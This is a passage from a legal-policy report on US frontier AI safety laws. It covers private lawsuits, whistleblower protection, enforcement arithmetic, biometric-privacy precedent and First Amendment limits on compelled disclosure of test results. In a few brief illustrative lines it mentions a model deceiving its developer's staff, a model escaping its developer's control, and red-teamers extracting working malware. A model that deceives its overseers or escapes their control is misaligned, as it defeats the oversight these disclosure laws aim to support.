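Moving the expiry date to 30 September 2030 would give Congress the third incident report, along with most of the third round of audits, nine months before the law ended. If Congress preferred to keep the three-year term, it could require a final report by 1 July 2029. Without either change, the Under Secretary would still hold the 2029 incident reports after the law expired, but nobody would have to summarise them.

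## Private suits and how they combine with public enforcement

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois don't give members of the public a right to sue over disclosure failures (a private right of action), so they can't sue over a missing safety report if an attorney general decides not to. People who lose money, are injured or lose their jobs can still go to court, but they have to prove more than a breach of the disclosure rules.

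### The wording of each statute

As enacted, California's SB 53 lets only the state attorney general sue for a civil penalty. Unlike the other two laws, it does not expressly rule out a private right of action, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) nevertheless concludes that private parties can't sue over noncompliance. That is probably right, because California courts recognise a private right only where the legislature clearly meant to create one. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost liability provisions and that technology companies had lobbied to weaken it.

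Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0538*) allows only the attorney general to sue for penalties and states that it creates no private right of action. The penalty section of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026) has a similar provision. Neither provision stops people from suing under other laws, and the Illinois act expressly preserves existing rights and remedies.

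The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House, neither creates nor rules out a private right to sue developers. Federal courts rarely infer such a right when Congress has not written one. The general state laws that the bill would leave in place probably include most negligence and consumer protection law.

| Law or bill | Agency or US attorney general | State attorney general | Private people |
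|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None | Sues for penalties | Employees can sue over retaliation |
| New York RAISE Act | State office can fine developers over missing or false ownership statements | Sues for other penalties | No right to sue under the act |
| Illinois SB 315 | State agency can fine developers over missing or false ownership statements | Sues for other penalties | No right to sue under the act |
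| FRONTIER Act | US attorney general sues | Can sue after opting in | Only against a licensed verifier, for wilful misconduct |
| Online Privacy Act | New federal privacy agency | States can sue | Individuals can sue |
| Illinois biometric privacy law | None named | None named | Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue |

### Employees who report problems

SB 53 lets some employees sue. It protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester would qualify, but an accountant who noticed that the company had never paid for a promised outside assessment probably would not.

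Suppose a tester tells the attorney general that her employer skipped a safety test its framework promised, and her manager dismisses her a week later. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. Her employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. While the case continues, she can ask a judge for a temporary order, and the judge must consider whether her dismissal would discourage colleagues from speaking up. If she wins, the court can order her employer to pay her lawyers' fees.

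The whistleblower protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives developers' incident reports. A tester who reported to that office would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The legislature could fix this by adding the office to the list of covered recipients.

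Illinois protects employees who report to its emergency management agency, but its frontier law bars all private suits under it, including suits by those employees. The attorney general can't seek a penalty for retaliation under the law either. An employee would probably have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the frontier law leaves in force.

New York's general labour law also lets employees sue over retaliation. In September 2026 the state's attorney general urged AI workers to report "information about dangerous and potentially illegal activity", according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

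A retaliation suit compensates the employee but doesn't make the developer publish anything. It helps enforcement mainly because employees who can sue have less to fear from telling officials about a false report.

### Customers who relied on a false statement

California's Unfair Competition Law, which the attorney general used against OpenAI, also lets private people sue. Courts have allowed private suits under it for violations of other statutes, including some that don't allow private suits themselves. A customer might therefore sue under it over a breach of SB 53. The developer would reply that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general, but without an explicit bar in SB 53, the customer would have a reasonable argument.

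To sue, the customer must have lost money or property. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that buyers of locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." met this test if they would not otherwise have bought them. A design firm might pay $40,000 for a year's access to a model because the developer's website promises a monthly security test. If the developer never ran one, the firm could ask for some of its money back, but it couldn't collect SB 53's penalties. A customer that had never read the promise would probably lose.

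Under an amendment signed in March 2026, private plaintiffs in New York can sue only over deceptive practices, and only the attorney general can sue over unfair or abusive ones, according to Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices Act* (2026). Private claims must also concern conduct that affects consumers broadly, and courts have usually excluded private contract disputes (HSF Kramer, 2026). A false statement on a developer's public website would probably qualify, but a false answer to one corporate customer during negotiations probably wouldn't.

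Deception claims work best against specific statements. Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* reports that in 2024 the Texas attorney general investigated an AI healthcare company over how it had described its product. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) advises companies to make their public statements about AI match their documented practices. A company can do that by improving its practices or by deleting the statements, but a legal duty to publish certain facts limits what it can delete.

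### Injured people and investors

A person injured by a model can sue for negligence without relying on a frontier AI law. They must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The developer's published framework helps prove the first, because it records which precautions the developer considers sensible. In California, a developer that breaks its framework also violates SB 53. State law presumes that someone who violates a statute was negligent if the legislature meant the statute to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person.

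Causation is harder to prove. Suppose a developer skips a promised test of whether its model helps people attack industrial equipment, and a criminal uses the model to cut off a hospital's power. An injured patient would have to show that the test would have found the problem, that the developer would have fixed it, and that the criminal couldn't have managed just as well with another tool. New York's act expressly lets large developers argue that someone else was responsible.

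Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) explains. This could matter after an unplanned incident like the Hugging Face attack.

Investors can sue over false safety statements under federal securities law. They must show that the company misled them about something important, knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate the main rule against misleading investors, although a half-truth can. Investors could therefore sue over a misleading transparency report, but they would rarely have a case if the company published no report at all.

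An investor suit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, shows what such a case might look like. In 2018 Google discovered that a software bug had exposed the data of users of its social network, Google+. Alphabet then told investors in its quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court allowed the suit to proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled it for $350 million in 2024.

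Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois act counts a fall in the value of shares as property damage. This exclusion only affects whether an incident counts as catastrophic under those acts, so investors keep their ordinary rights. However, federal law usually stops investors from demanding a company's internal documents until a judge has found their complaint strong enough to proceed, so they first need evidence from another source, such as a whistleblower, a journalist or a published audit.

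### Standing in federal court

A plaintiff in federal court must have a concrete injury, even if Congress has given her a right to sue. The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to businesses such as lenders. The Supreme Court let those 1,853 people seek damages over the false alerts, but not the other 6,332, because TransUnion had not sent their files to any business.

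Suppose Congress let every user of a frontier model collect $500 if the developer failed to publish its transparency report. Most users would never have read the report, so its absence wouldn't have changed anything they did. They would be in much the same position as the 6,332 class members in TransUnion v. Ramirez who lacked standing to seek damages in federal court because their misleading credit files were never sent to third parties.

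The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached a similar result on a publication duty in *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020). Illinois requires companies that collect fingerprints to publish a policy on keeping and deleting them, tell each person in writing what they are collecting, and get that person's written consent. Christine Bryant had given her fingerprint to use a vending machine at work. The court held that she could sue in federal court over the missing consent but not over the missing policy, because the company owed the publication duty to the public in general. The duty to publish a frontier AI framework is also owed to the public in general.

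*FEC v. Akins* (1998) may be an exception. The Supreme Court let voters sue for information about a lobbying group's finances because they needed it to judge candidates. A researcher who couldn't complete a specific study without a developer's report could make a similar argument, but she would still need to show that the missing information had harmed her, as the Court emphasised in *TransUnion*.

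These limits don't bind state courts. A state legislature could let people sue in its courts over a missing report, subject to the state's own rules on who may sue. Companies often move large class actions to federal court, but if the plaintiffs lack standing there, the federal judge has to send the state claims back to state court.

### Using several enforcers without duplicating cases

The *Online Privacy Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from Representative Zoe Lofgren (D-CA), would create a Digital Privacy Agency that could investigate and sue companies. States and individuals could sue too. The bill defines privacy harm to include "potential" adverse consequences. The agency would not have to show that it had been injured itself, but individuals suing in federal court would still have to meet the TransUnion test.

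Some AI bills take a similar approach to physical and financial harm. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and injured people sue over defective AI systems. In October 2026 a House Democrat released a draft meant to help people harmed by AI sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Neither proposal is aimed at developers that fail to publish a report but haven't hurt anyone.

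With more than one enforcer, a company could face several suits over the same violation. Legislators have five main ways to manage this:

- **Notice periods.** Under the federal Clean Water Act, private citizens must usually give the polluter and the government 60 days' notice before suing. If a watchdog group sent such a notice about a missing safety report on 1 March, the attorney general would have until 30 April to decide whether to take the case.
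- **Rights to cure.** In the New York State Senate's *Section 778-DDD* (2026), the attorney general must send a company a letter that describes the violation and gives it time to fix the problem. This suits missing reports, because publishing one solves most of the problem. But a developer could wait for a letter every time, so the right should apply only to its first violation.
- **Stays.** A court pauses one case while another proceeds. The FRONTIER Act would do this to state suits that overlap with a federal one, and the Clean Water Act bars most citizen suits if the government is already pursuing the violation diligently.
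- **Caps on damages.** Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 628* (2014) shows one version, which limits a buyer to three times her actual losses plus attorney's fees. It would do little for someone denied a safety report, since three times a loss of zero is still zero.
- **Suits on the government's behalf.** Under the federal False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The government can take over the case.

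Suits on the government's behalf also avoid most of the standing problem, because the Supreme Court held in 2000 that a False Claims Act plaintiff can rely on the government's injury. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that these suits give private people too much of the government's power, but other courts have upheld them.

California already uses a similar system to enforce Proposition 65, which requires businesses to warn people about listed chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. Anyone can sue in the public interest over a missing warning after giving 60 days' notice, and can keep a quarter of the penalty. A quarter of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $250,000, enough to pay for a simple case about a missing framework.

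### The chance that at least one enforcer acts

Supporters of multiple enforcers argue that a violation missed by one may be caught by another. Suppose a federal agency would act on a given violation with probability 0.2, a state with probability 0.2 and private plaintiffs with probability 0.3. If the three act independently, the chance that all of them do nothing is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.448.

At least one therefore acts with probability 0.552, or about 55%, which is much better than any of them alone.

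For frontier AI, the three probably wouldn't act independently, because they would often learn about a violation from the same company report. Nobody would sue if the company concealed the violation when it wrote that report.

Let d be the probability that the report reveals the violation, and assume for now that there is no other source. To keep each enforcer's overall chance of acting the same, divide it by d to find how often it acts on violations that it knows about. If d is 0.4, the agency and the state each act on half of the violations they learn about (0.2/0.4), and private plaintiffs act on three quarters (0.3/0.4). At least one then acts with probability

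0.4 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.375.

| Chance that the report reveals the violation | Chance that at least one enforcer acts |
|---|---|
| Enforcers learn of violations independently | 55% |
| 60% | 47% |
| 40% | 38% |
| 30% | 30% |

In the last row, private plaintiffs sue over every violation the report reveals. The agency and the state add nothing, because they act only on violations that private plaintiffs are already pursuing.

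With the same numbers, a new source of information can increase enforcement more than a new enforcer can. If d is 0.4, adding a fourth enforcer that reads the same report and acts on half of the violations the report reveals raises the chance that someone acts only from 37.5% to 38.75%. If whistleblowers or auditors instead reveal a quarter of the violations that the report hides, the chance that the enforcers find out rises from 40% to 55%, and the chance that at least one acts rises to about 52%.

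The probabilities are invented, and real enforcers also learn from journalists and victims. Even so, a legislature that can pass only one reform would probably get more from stronger whistleblower protection or audits than from a private right of action.

### What happened under Illinois's biometric privacy law

Illinois has tested private enforcement on a large scale. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 regulates how companies collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data. A plaintiff can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if they are higher, plus attorney's fees.

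Few people sued in the early years. That changed after the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that people could sue in state court without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. In that case, a theme park had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint without written consent. Plaintiffs have since filed well over a thousand suits, many against employers that used fingerprint scanners to record working hours.

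Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case over its use of face recognition on users' photos, and Google settled a similar case for $100 million. The railway BNSF settled for $75 million with truck drivers whose fingerprints it had scanned. In the Facebook case, the judge awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $97.5 million.

In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. An employee who scanned her finger twice a day for 250 days a year over four years would have made 2,000 scans. At $1,000 per scan, a careless employer could have owed her $2 million. White Castle, a restaurant chain, estimated that it could owe about 9,500 workers more than $17 billion, though it later settled for $9.4 million. The court said judges could award less than the maximum and urged the legislature to reconsider the law.

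Legislators amended the act in August 2024 so that a person can recover only once for repeated collection of the same data by the same method. The employee in the example would therefore get $1,000 or $5,000. Trial judges then disagreed about whether the new limit applied to suits filed before it took effect.

Texas has had a biometric privacy law since 2009, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. No attorney general used it until February 2022, when the state sued Meta, Facebook's parent. Private plaintiffs in Illinois had sued Facebook over the same technology in 2015. But Texas won more, settling with Meta for $1.4 billion in 2024.

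### Would private suits help or hurt safety disclosure?

Supporters of private suits say plaintiffs can act when an agency lacks staff or interest, and the thirteen years that passed before the first Texas case support this argument. Staffing is also a concern for the frontier laws. On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a special unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other technology laws. Ten days later, Legal 500 reported that the unit was still hiring lawyers, and the act was due to take effect on 1 January.

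AI plaintiffs would find violations harder to detect than biometric plaintiffs did, though. An employee knows that she scanned her finger and never signed a consent form. Outsiders can see that an AI developer hasn't published a framework, but not that it failed to run a test. Private suits would therefore help most with missing documents, which an attorney general can also spot easily.

Opponents say private suits reward claims over technical violations. Experience in Illinois supports this, since many employers there faced claims over missing paperwork without any evidence that anyone had misused a fingerprint. Suits over frontier AI would involve far fewer defendants because there are only a handful of developers, but each developer may have a huge number of users. If a state let each of 10 million users collect $1,000 over one late report, the developer could owe $10 billion.

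Opponents also argue that companies afraid of lawsuits will disclose less. The arithmetic above shows how this could weaken enforcement. Suppose a developer's reports reveal 60% of its violations, and the agency and the state each act on a third of those. At least one of them acts on 33% of all violations. Adding private plaintiffs who sue over half of the revealed violations raises this to 47%. But if the developer responds with vaguer reports that reveal less than 43% of its violations, the total falls below 33%, and private suits have reduced enforcement overall.

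Illinois doesn't show whether that would happen. Its suits punished companies for failing to give notice, so the safest response was to give more notice. Google did withhold from people in Illinois an app feature that matched users' selfies to paintings, but it also withheld the feature in Texas, where private people can't bring such suits. A suit over a safety report's contents would create a different incentive, because the developer could protect itself by saying less.

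A state could avoid much of this risk by allowing private suits only over documents that a developer hasn't published. After giving the developer and the attorney general 60 days' notice, a watchdog group could ask a state court to order publication. A developer that lost would pay the group's reasonable legal costs but no damages per user. Existing deception law would still cover false statements, and a savings clause could let pending suits finish if the disclosure law expired.

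## Whether the First Amendment allows mandatory disclosure of test results

A developer that objects to a disclosure law can ask a court to block it before the state sues. Its best argument would probably be that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has long read this to include a freedom to stay silent. In 1943 it ruled that West Virginia could not make schoolchildren salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. In 1977 it ruled that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his licence plate.

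Companies also have a First Amendment right not to speak, though it is weaker when the speech is about what they sell. California's SB 53 makes developers publish information they might prefer to withhold, so a judge would ask whether the state has a good enough reason. But governments often require disclosures, usually without constitutional difficulty. For example, food companies list the sugar in their products, railways report accidents and charities file accounts.

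### Levels of scrutiny

| Test | When courts use it | What the state has to show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Required commercial statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The duty is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Other rules on commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is not more extensive than necessary |
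| Strict scrutiny | Most other laws that compel a particular message | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

Judges usually uphold disclosure laws under *Zauderer* but strike them down under strict scrutiny, so lawyers fight hard over which test applies. The answer depends largely on whether the required statement is commercial speech. An advertisement is the clearest example, because it proposes a sale. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Oregon and seven other western states, also counts statements about the terms of a possible transaction.

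The *Zauderer* test comes from a 1985 case about Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer who advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device and promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. He didn't mention that they might still have to pay court costs. Ohio disciplined him for the omission, and the Supreme Court upheld that part of the punishment. It reasoned that a business has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about its own services.

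*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) narrowed the *Zauderer* test. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion is a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centres to state that they had no licence. Although that statement was factual, the requirement failed even under *Zauderer*, because the state had no evidence that visitors were confused and the centres had to put the notice in their advertisements in as many as 13 languages. The Court added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

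Scientific disagreement can also make a statement controversial. California's Proposition 65 required a cancer warning for glyphosate, a weedkiller, after the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as a probable cause of cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency disagreed with that classification. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that the warning requirement failed intermediate scrutiny because California could have spread its message in less burdensome ways than making companies do it.

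### Two reporting laws that failed in 2024

California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report to the state whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other kinds of content. X Corp. sued. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that these reports were not commercial speech, because a company had to restate its policies in the state's terms and so take a position on disputed political questions. The court found that the reporting duty probably failed strict scrutiny, because California could have asked companies only whether they moderated certain kinds of content, without making them define each kind.

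A few weeks earlier, the trade group NetChoice had won a similar ruling against another California law, which required online businesses to report on the risks that their features posed to children. The reports were confidential, but the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because businesses had to give opinions on what might harm children. *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a later Ninth Circuit opinion, explains that both results depended on the subjective and political nature of the information.

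NetChoice's case is an awkward precedent for AI safety laws, which also make companies assess whether their products could cause harm. The state could reply that the judges there were worried about companies censoring content for the government, whereas a frontier developer assesses whether its model could help someone kill people or could escape the developer's control. A developer could answer that a model that explains how to grow a dangerous virus does harm through words, so the developer must also judge the harm in speech. But testers can measure whether such instructions work, but not whether an article is bad for children.

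### Oregon's drug price reports

Oregon requires a drug company to file a report if a drug costs at least $100 a month and its price rose by 10% or more in the previous year. The report covers prices, costs, profits and the factors that contributed to the increase. The state's rules require a narrative explanation of those factors. An agency then publishes most of the information on its website.

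A trial judge struck down Oregon's entire reporting requirement in 2024, partly because it made companies justify themselves on a controversial topic. The Ninth Circuit reversed, 2–1, in August 2025. The majority treated the reports as commercial speech because they gave buyers economic information about specific products. It reasoned that a company could state its reasons for a price increase as historical fact, without giving an opinion, and could add its own explanation. Oregon's lawyers had told the court that a list as short as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" would be enough.

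The majority applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* would have been enough. Oregon had no data showing that its law lowered prices, but it had never claimed the law would. It wanted to reduce the gap between what drug companies and buyers know, and the majority thought it common sense that publishing the information would do so. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part because he thought the sections on pricing strategy went beyond the terms of a sale and should have faced strict scrutiny.

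A state defending an AI law could follow Oregon's example in describing the law's aim. California could much more easily show that SB 53 helps customers and officials learn what developers know about their models than that it prevents catastrophes. To support the second claim, it would need some evidence that publishing test summaries makes a disaster less likely.

### The climate ruling of November 2026

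Newsom signed two climate disclosure laws in October 2023. State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, also wrote SB 253, which requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives the court's estimate that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

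Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) sets out the emissions categories in SB 253. For a bakery chain, Scope 1 would include emissions from the gas it burns in its ovens, and Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys. Scope 3 would cover sources it doesn't own or control, such as the farms that grow its wheat. Scope 3 reporting was due to start in 2027.

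On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 that the Scope 1 and 2 rules could stay in force while the case continues. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's majority opinion compares emissions figures to "product warnings in capital markets", because high emissions can signal a risk to investors. The figures were factual and concerned a company's own operations, and companies did not have to accept blame for them or endorse the state's climate policy. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority also credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under similar reporting requirements. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny and again left open whether the *Zauderer* standard would be enough.

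The majority held that Scope 3 reporting probably fails because it concerns other people's conduct that is too far removed from the company's own business. The majority therefore did not treat it as commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. SB 261 probably fails as a whole. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* explains that SB 261 requires companies to make predictive and subjective judgements about climate risks, business strategy and future operations.

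The ruling addresses only who is likely to win, and the trial judge has not yet ruled on the merits. The trial judge must also decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without its Scope 3 rule, although the act has a severability clause. Either side could ask a larger panel of the court or the Supreme Court to review the decision. Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked all of SB 253, since he didn't think usefulness to investors alone makes emissions figures commercial speech.

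### xAI v. Bonta

The closest case to a challenge to SB 53 concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used, covering twelve topics. They include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serve the system's purpose
- roughly how many data points there are, and of what types
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information
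- whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and when it collected and first used them
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compels speech, is too vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In January 2026 Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, called AB 2013 "modest on its face" but thought the case worth following for the constitutional arguments it previewed. xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law against it during the lawsuit. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win.

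On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's law requiring AI developers to disclose information about their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of his reasoning. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help people decide which model to use or rely on. For example, someone with a medical question might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data.

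xAI had argued that California was trying to influence what its models say by targeting the data behind them. It quoted a passage about biased data, but Bernal traced that passage to a labour federation's arguments for the bill and found nothing like it in the act. Some customers might use the summaries to avoid models they considered politically biased. He thought they were entitled to do so.

Bernal was inclined to think that AB 2013 met the *Zauderer* standard, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has made little use of *Zauderer* outside cases on misleading advertising. He found it hard to believe that no customer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but said later evidence might show that they have little value or that the law demands more than it needs to. xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, which was not enough for an injunction. Bernal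 only declined to suspend the law for now, so AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* goes too far in calling this the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law.

He also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage, because the list of topics makes clear what a "high-level summary" must include. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments but specifies much less about what they must include, so a vagueness claim against it would be somewhat stronger.

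xAI appealed. In July the California attorney general told the Ninth Circuit that the disclosures were "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November, nine days after the climate ruling. According to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, they appeared sceptical of xAI's request and cited the court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

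If xAI loses the appeal, the judges may decide only that Bernal was right to refuse a preliminary injunction, and the case would continue. A ruling on whether *Zauderer* or intermediate scrutiny applies would matter more for SB 53. Under *Zauderer*, California would have to prove much less about whether safety summaries work, and it has little evidence of that so far.

### Four things a developer might have to publish

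None of these rulings concerns AI safety tests, so a judge would have to reason from cases about emissions, drug prices and training data. The table's last column is a prediction based on the Ninth Circuit's decisions.

| Item | Fact or opinion? | Closest ruling | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Fact | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Duty upheld |
| Summary of a red-team exercise | Mostly fact, if it says what testers did and found | Oregon drug prices | Duty upheld |
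| Judgement that catastrophic risk is low | Opinion about the future | SB 261 on climate risk | Duty in serious doubt |
| Justification for a policy change | Fact if it gives the company's reasons, opinion if it defends them | Oregon drug prices | Duty upheld if courts read it narrowly |

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems. If a model solves 14 of 20 hacking problems, that score is a fact about the developer's own product, and developers often advertise such scores themselves. A developer that thought the number was misleading, perhaps because the released model refuses to hack, could say so next to the score, and the Oregon judges counted that kind of freedom in the state's favour. The state would have a weaker case if it made developers print the word "dangerous" beside any score above 12, because experts might disagree about that label, as they did about glyphosate.

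A summary of a red-team exercise, in which people try to make a model misbehave, can contain both facts and opinions. A developer might report that twelve testers spent 300 hours trying to get working malware out of its model and succeeded four times, which is factual, and add that "the safeguards held up well", which is an opinion. A law that requires the number of testers, the hours and the successes would mostly compel facts, which would make it easier to defend, and the precise figures would make the reports more useful.

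The developer might compare outside testers to the independent suppliers whose emissions a company reports under Scope 3. The comparison is weak, because the developer hires the testers and decides what they can use. A duty to report how customers had misused the model would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, since the developer doesn't control its customers.

**A judgement that catastrophic risk is low.** A developer that writes this predicts the behaviour of a new technology and of the people who might misuse it. Experts disagree about such predictions, and so do politicians. SB 261 probably fails because it forces companies to make judgements of this kind, and "catastrophic risk" is also a term that the legislature defined, which recalls the state's vocabulary in *X Corp.*

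California would reply that a developer under SB 53 chooses its own tests and thresholds and reports what it found, and that the law never requires it to call a risk low. In the earlier example of the biological test, "We compared the score with our threshold on 3 September and approved the release" is a statement about the past, like a drug company's reasons for a price increase. This argument may be enough to uphold the duty to report test results. It is weaker for SB 53's requirement to assess catastrophic risk, because a company that thinks the whole exercise is misguided must still carry out an assessment and summarise it.

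A developer that weakens its frontier AI framework has to publish a justification. If it writes that it dropped a monthly test because a newer test covers the same risk, it is explaining why it acted, and the Oregon ruling supports a duty to explain. But "justification" can also mean a defence of the decision, and the trial judge in Oregon objected to making companies justify themselves. Legislators could avoid the dispute by requiring "the reasons for the change" instead.

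### Reports that go only to an agency

Frontier developers send incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk to officials in confidence. The law is unsettled on whether this raises fewer free speech problems than publication, though it seems obvious that it should.

In the Oregon case, the drug companies argued that courts should presume strict scrutiny for every required report to an agency unless the report is commercial speech. Oregon argued that strict scrutiny should apply only if a report compels a political or ideological statement. The Ninth Circuit preferred Oregon's approach but did not have to choose, because Oregon won under both. It noted that two other federal appeals courts had used Oregon's approach, in cases about tax forms and investment managers' reports, and that tests designed for advertisements fit agency reports badly.

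The Oregon reports counted as commercial speech partly because the state published them for buyers. Customers don't see confidential AI incident reports, so under the drug companies' approach those reports might face strict scrutiny, while a public report with the same contents would not. The Oregon majority rejected that approach partly because it would produce similarly odd results. Under the state's approach, a report that an AI model injured someone would resemble the accident and chemical spill reports that governments have required for decades.

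A law requiring companies to give opinions isn't constitutional just because the opinions stay confidential, as NetChoice's case shows. The internal-use summaries are more vulnerable to challenge than the confidential incident reports, because they assess the risks of models not yet on sale. An incident report mostly records events, but the developer must also explain why the event qualifies. If it thinks a model deceived its staff, it must in effect say that the deception showed a greater risk of catastrophe. A legislature could instead require developers to describe the event and leave that conclusion to officials, which would also help with the reporting problems that the Hugging Face attack revealed.

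States could also publish developers' reports themselves. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of their earlier collections had gone to charity. The Court said the state could instead publish the financial forms that fundraisers filed. California could similarly require developers to file transparency reports with the state, which would post them on an official website. That would be easier to defend, and readers would have all the reports in one place.

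### The best arguments for each side

A developer challenging SB 53 would first argue that a safety report is not commercial speech because it doesn't offer anything for sale. If usefulness to customers were enough, it is hard to see what a state could not demand, since even a car company's views on trade policy might interest some buyers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Reply ISO Motion for Injunction Pending Appeal Chamber v. Randolph CD Cal* (2025) makes this argument about investors, arguing that California's theory has no limiting principle and that transparency for its own sake is mere curiosity. Judge Bennett's dissent shows that some judges find this persuasive.

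The developer would then argue that the state wants to pressure it rather than inform anyone. In the climate case, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce accused legislators in its *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph C.D. Cal* of openly planning to use compelled speech to shame companies. The developer could also point to SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million, which make each published sentence a legal risk. It could suggest that officials instead test the models and publish their own findings.

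California's best reply is that developers already treat test results as information for customers. Larger developers publish scores in their system cards and quote the favourable ones in their announcements. SB 53 requires them to disclose unfavourable results too, but leaves them free to explain those results. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply with the training data law, which suggests that developers can manage such duties. Officials also can't replace the reports with their own tests, because they have no access to a model before its release and may not know it exists.

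The state also has allies who defend disclosure on free speech grounds. The Knight Institute, which campaigns for free expression, argues in its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that a few large companies control what the public can learn about AI systems, and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. California should be careful with the second point, because the more a state defends a report as a contribution to public debate, the less the report looks like commercial speech.

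California has the better case for requiring disclosure of figures, test methods and past events, while developers have the better case against having to disclose forecasts. SB 53 requires both kinds of disclosure. Any such law would therefore benefit from a severability clause, under which judges keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. Without one, a court that struck down the duty to publish risk judgements might also strike down the duty to publish scores.

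### Other courts and lost time

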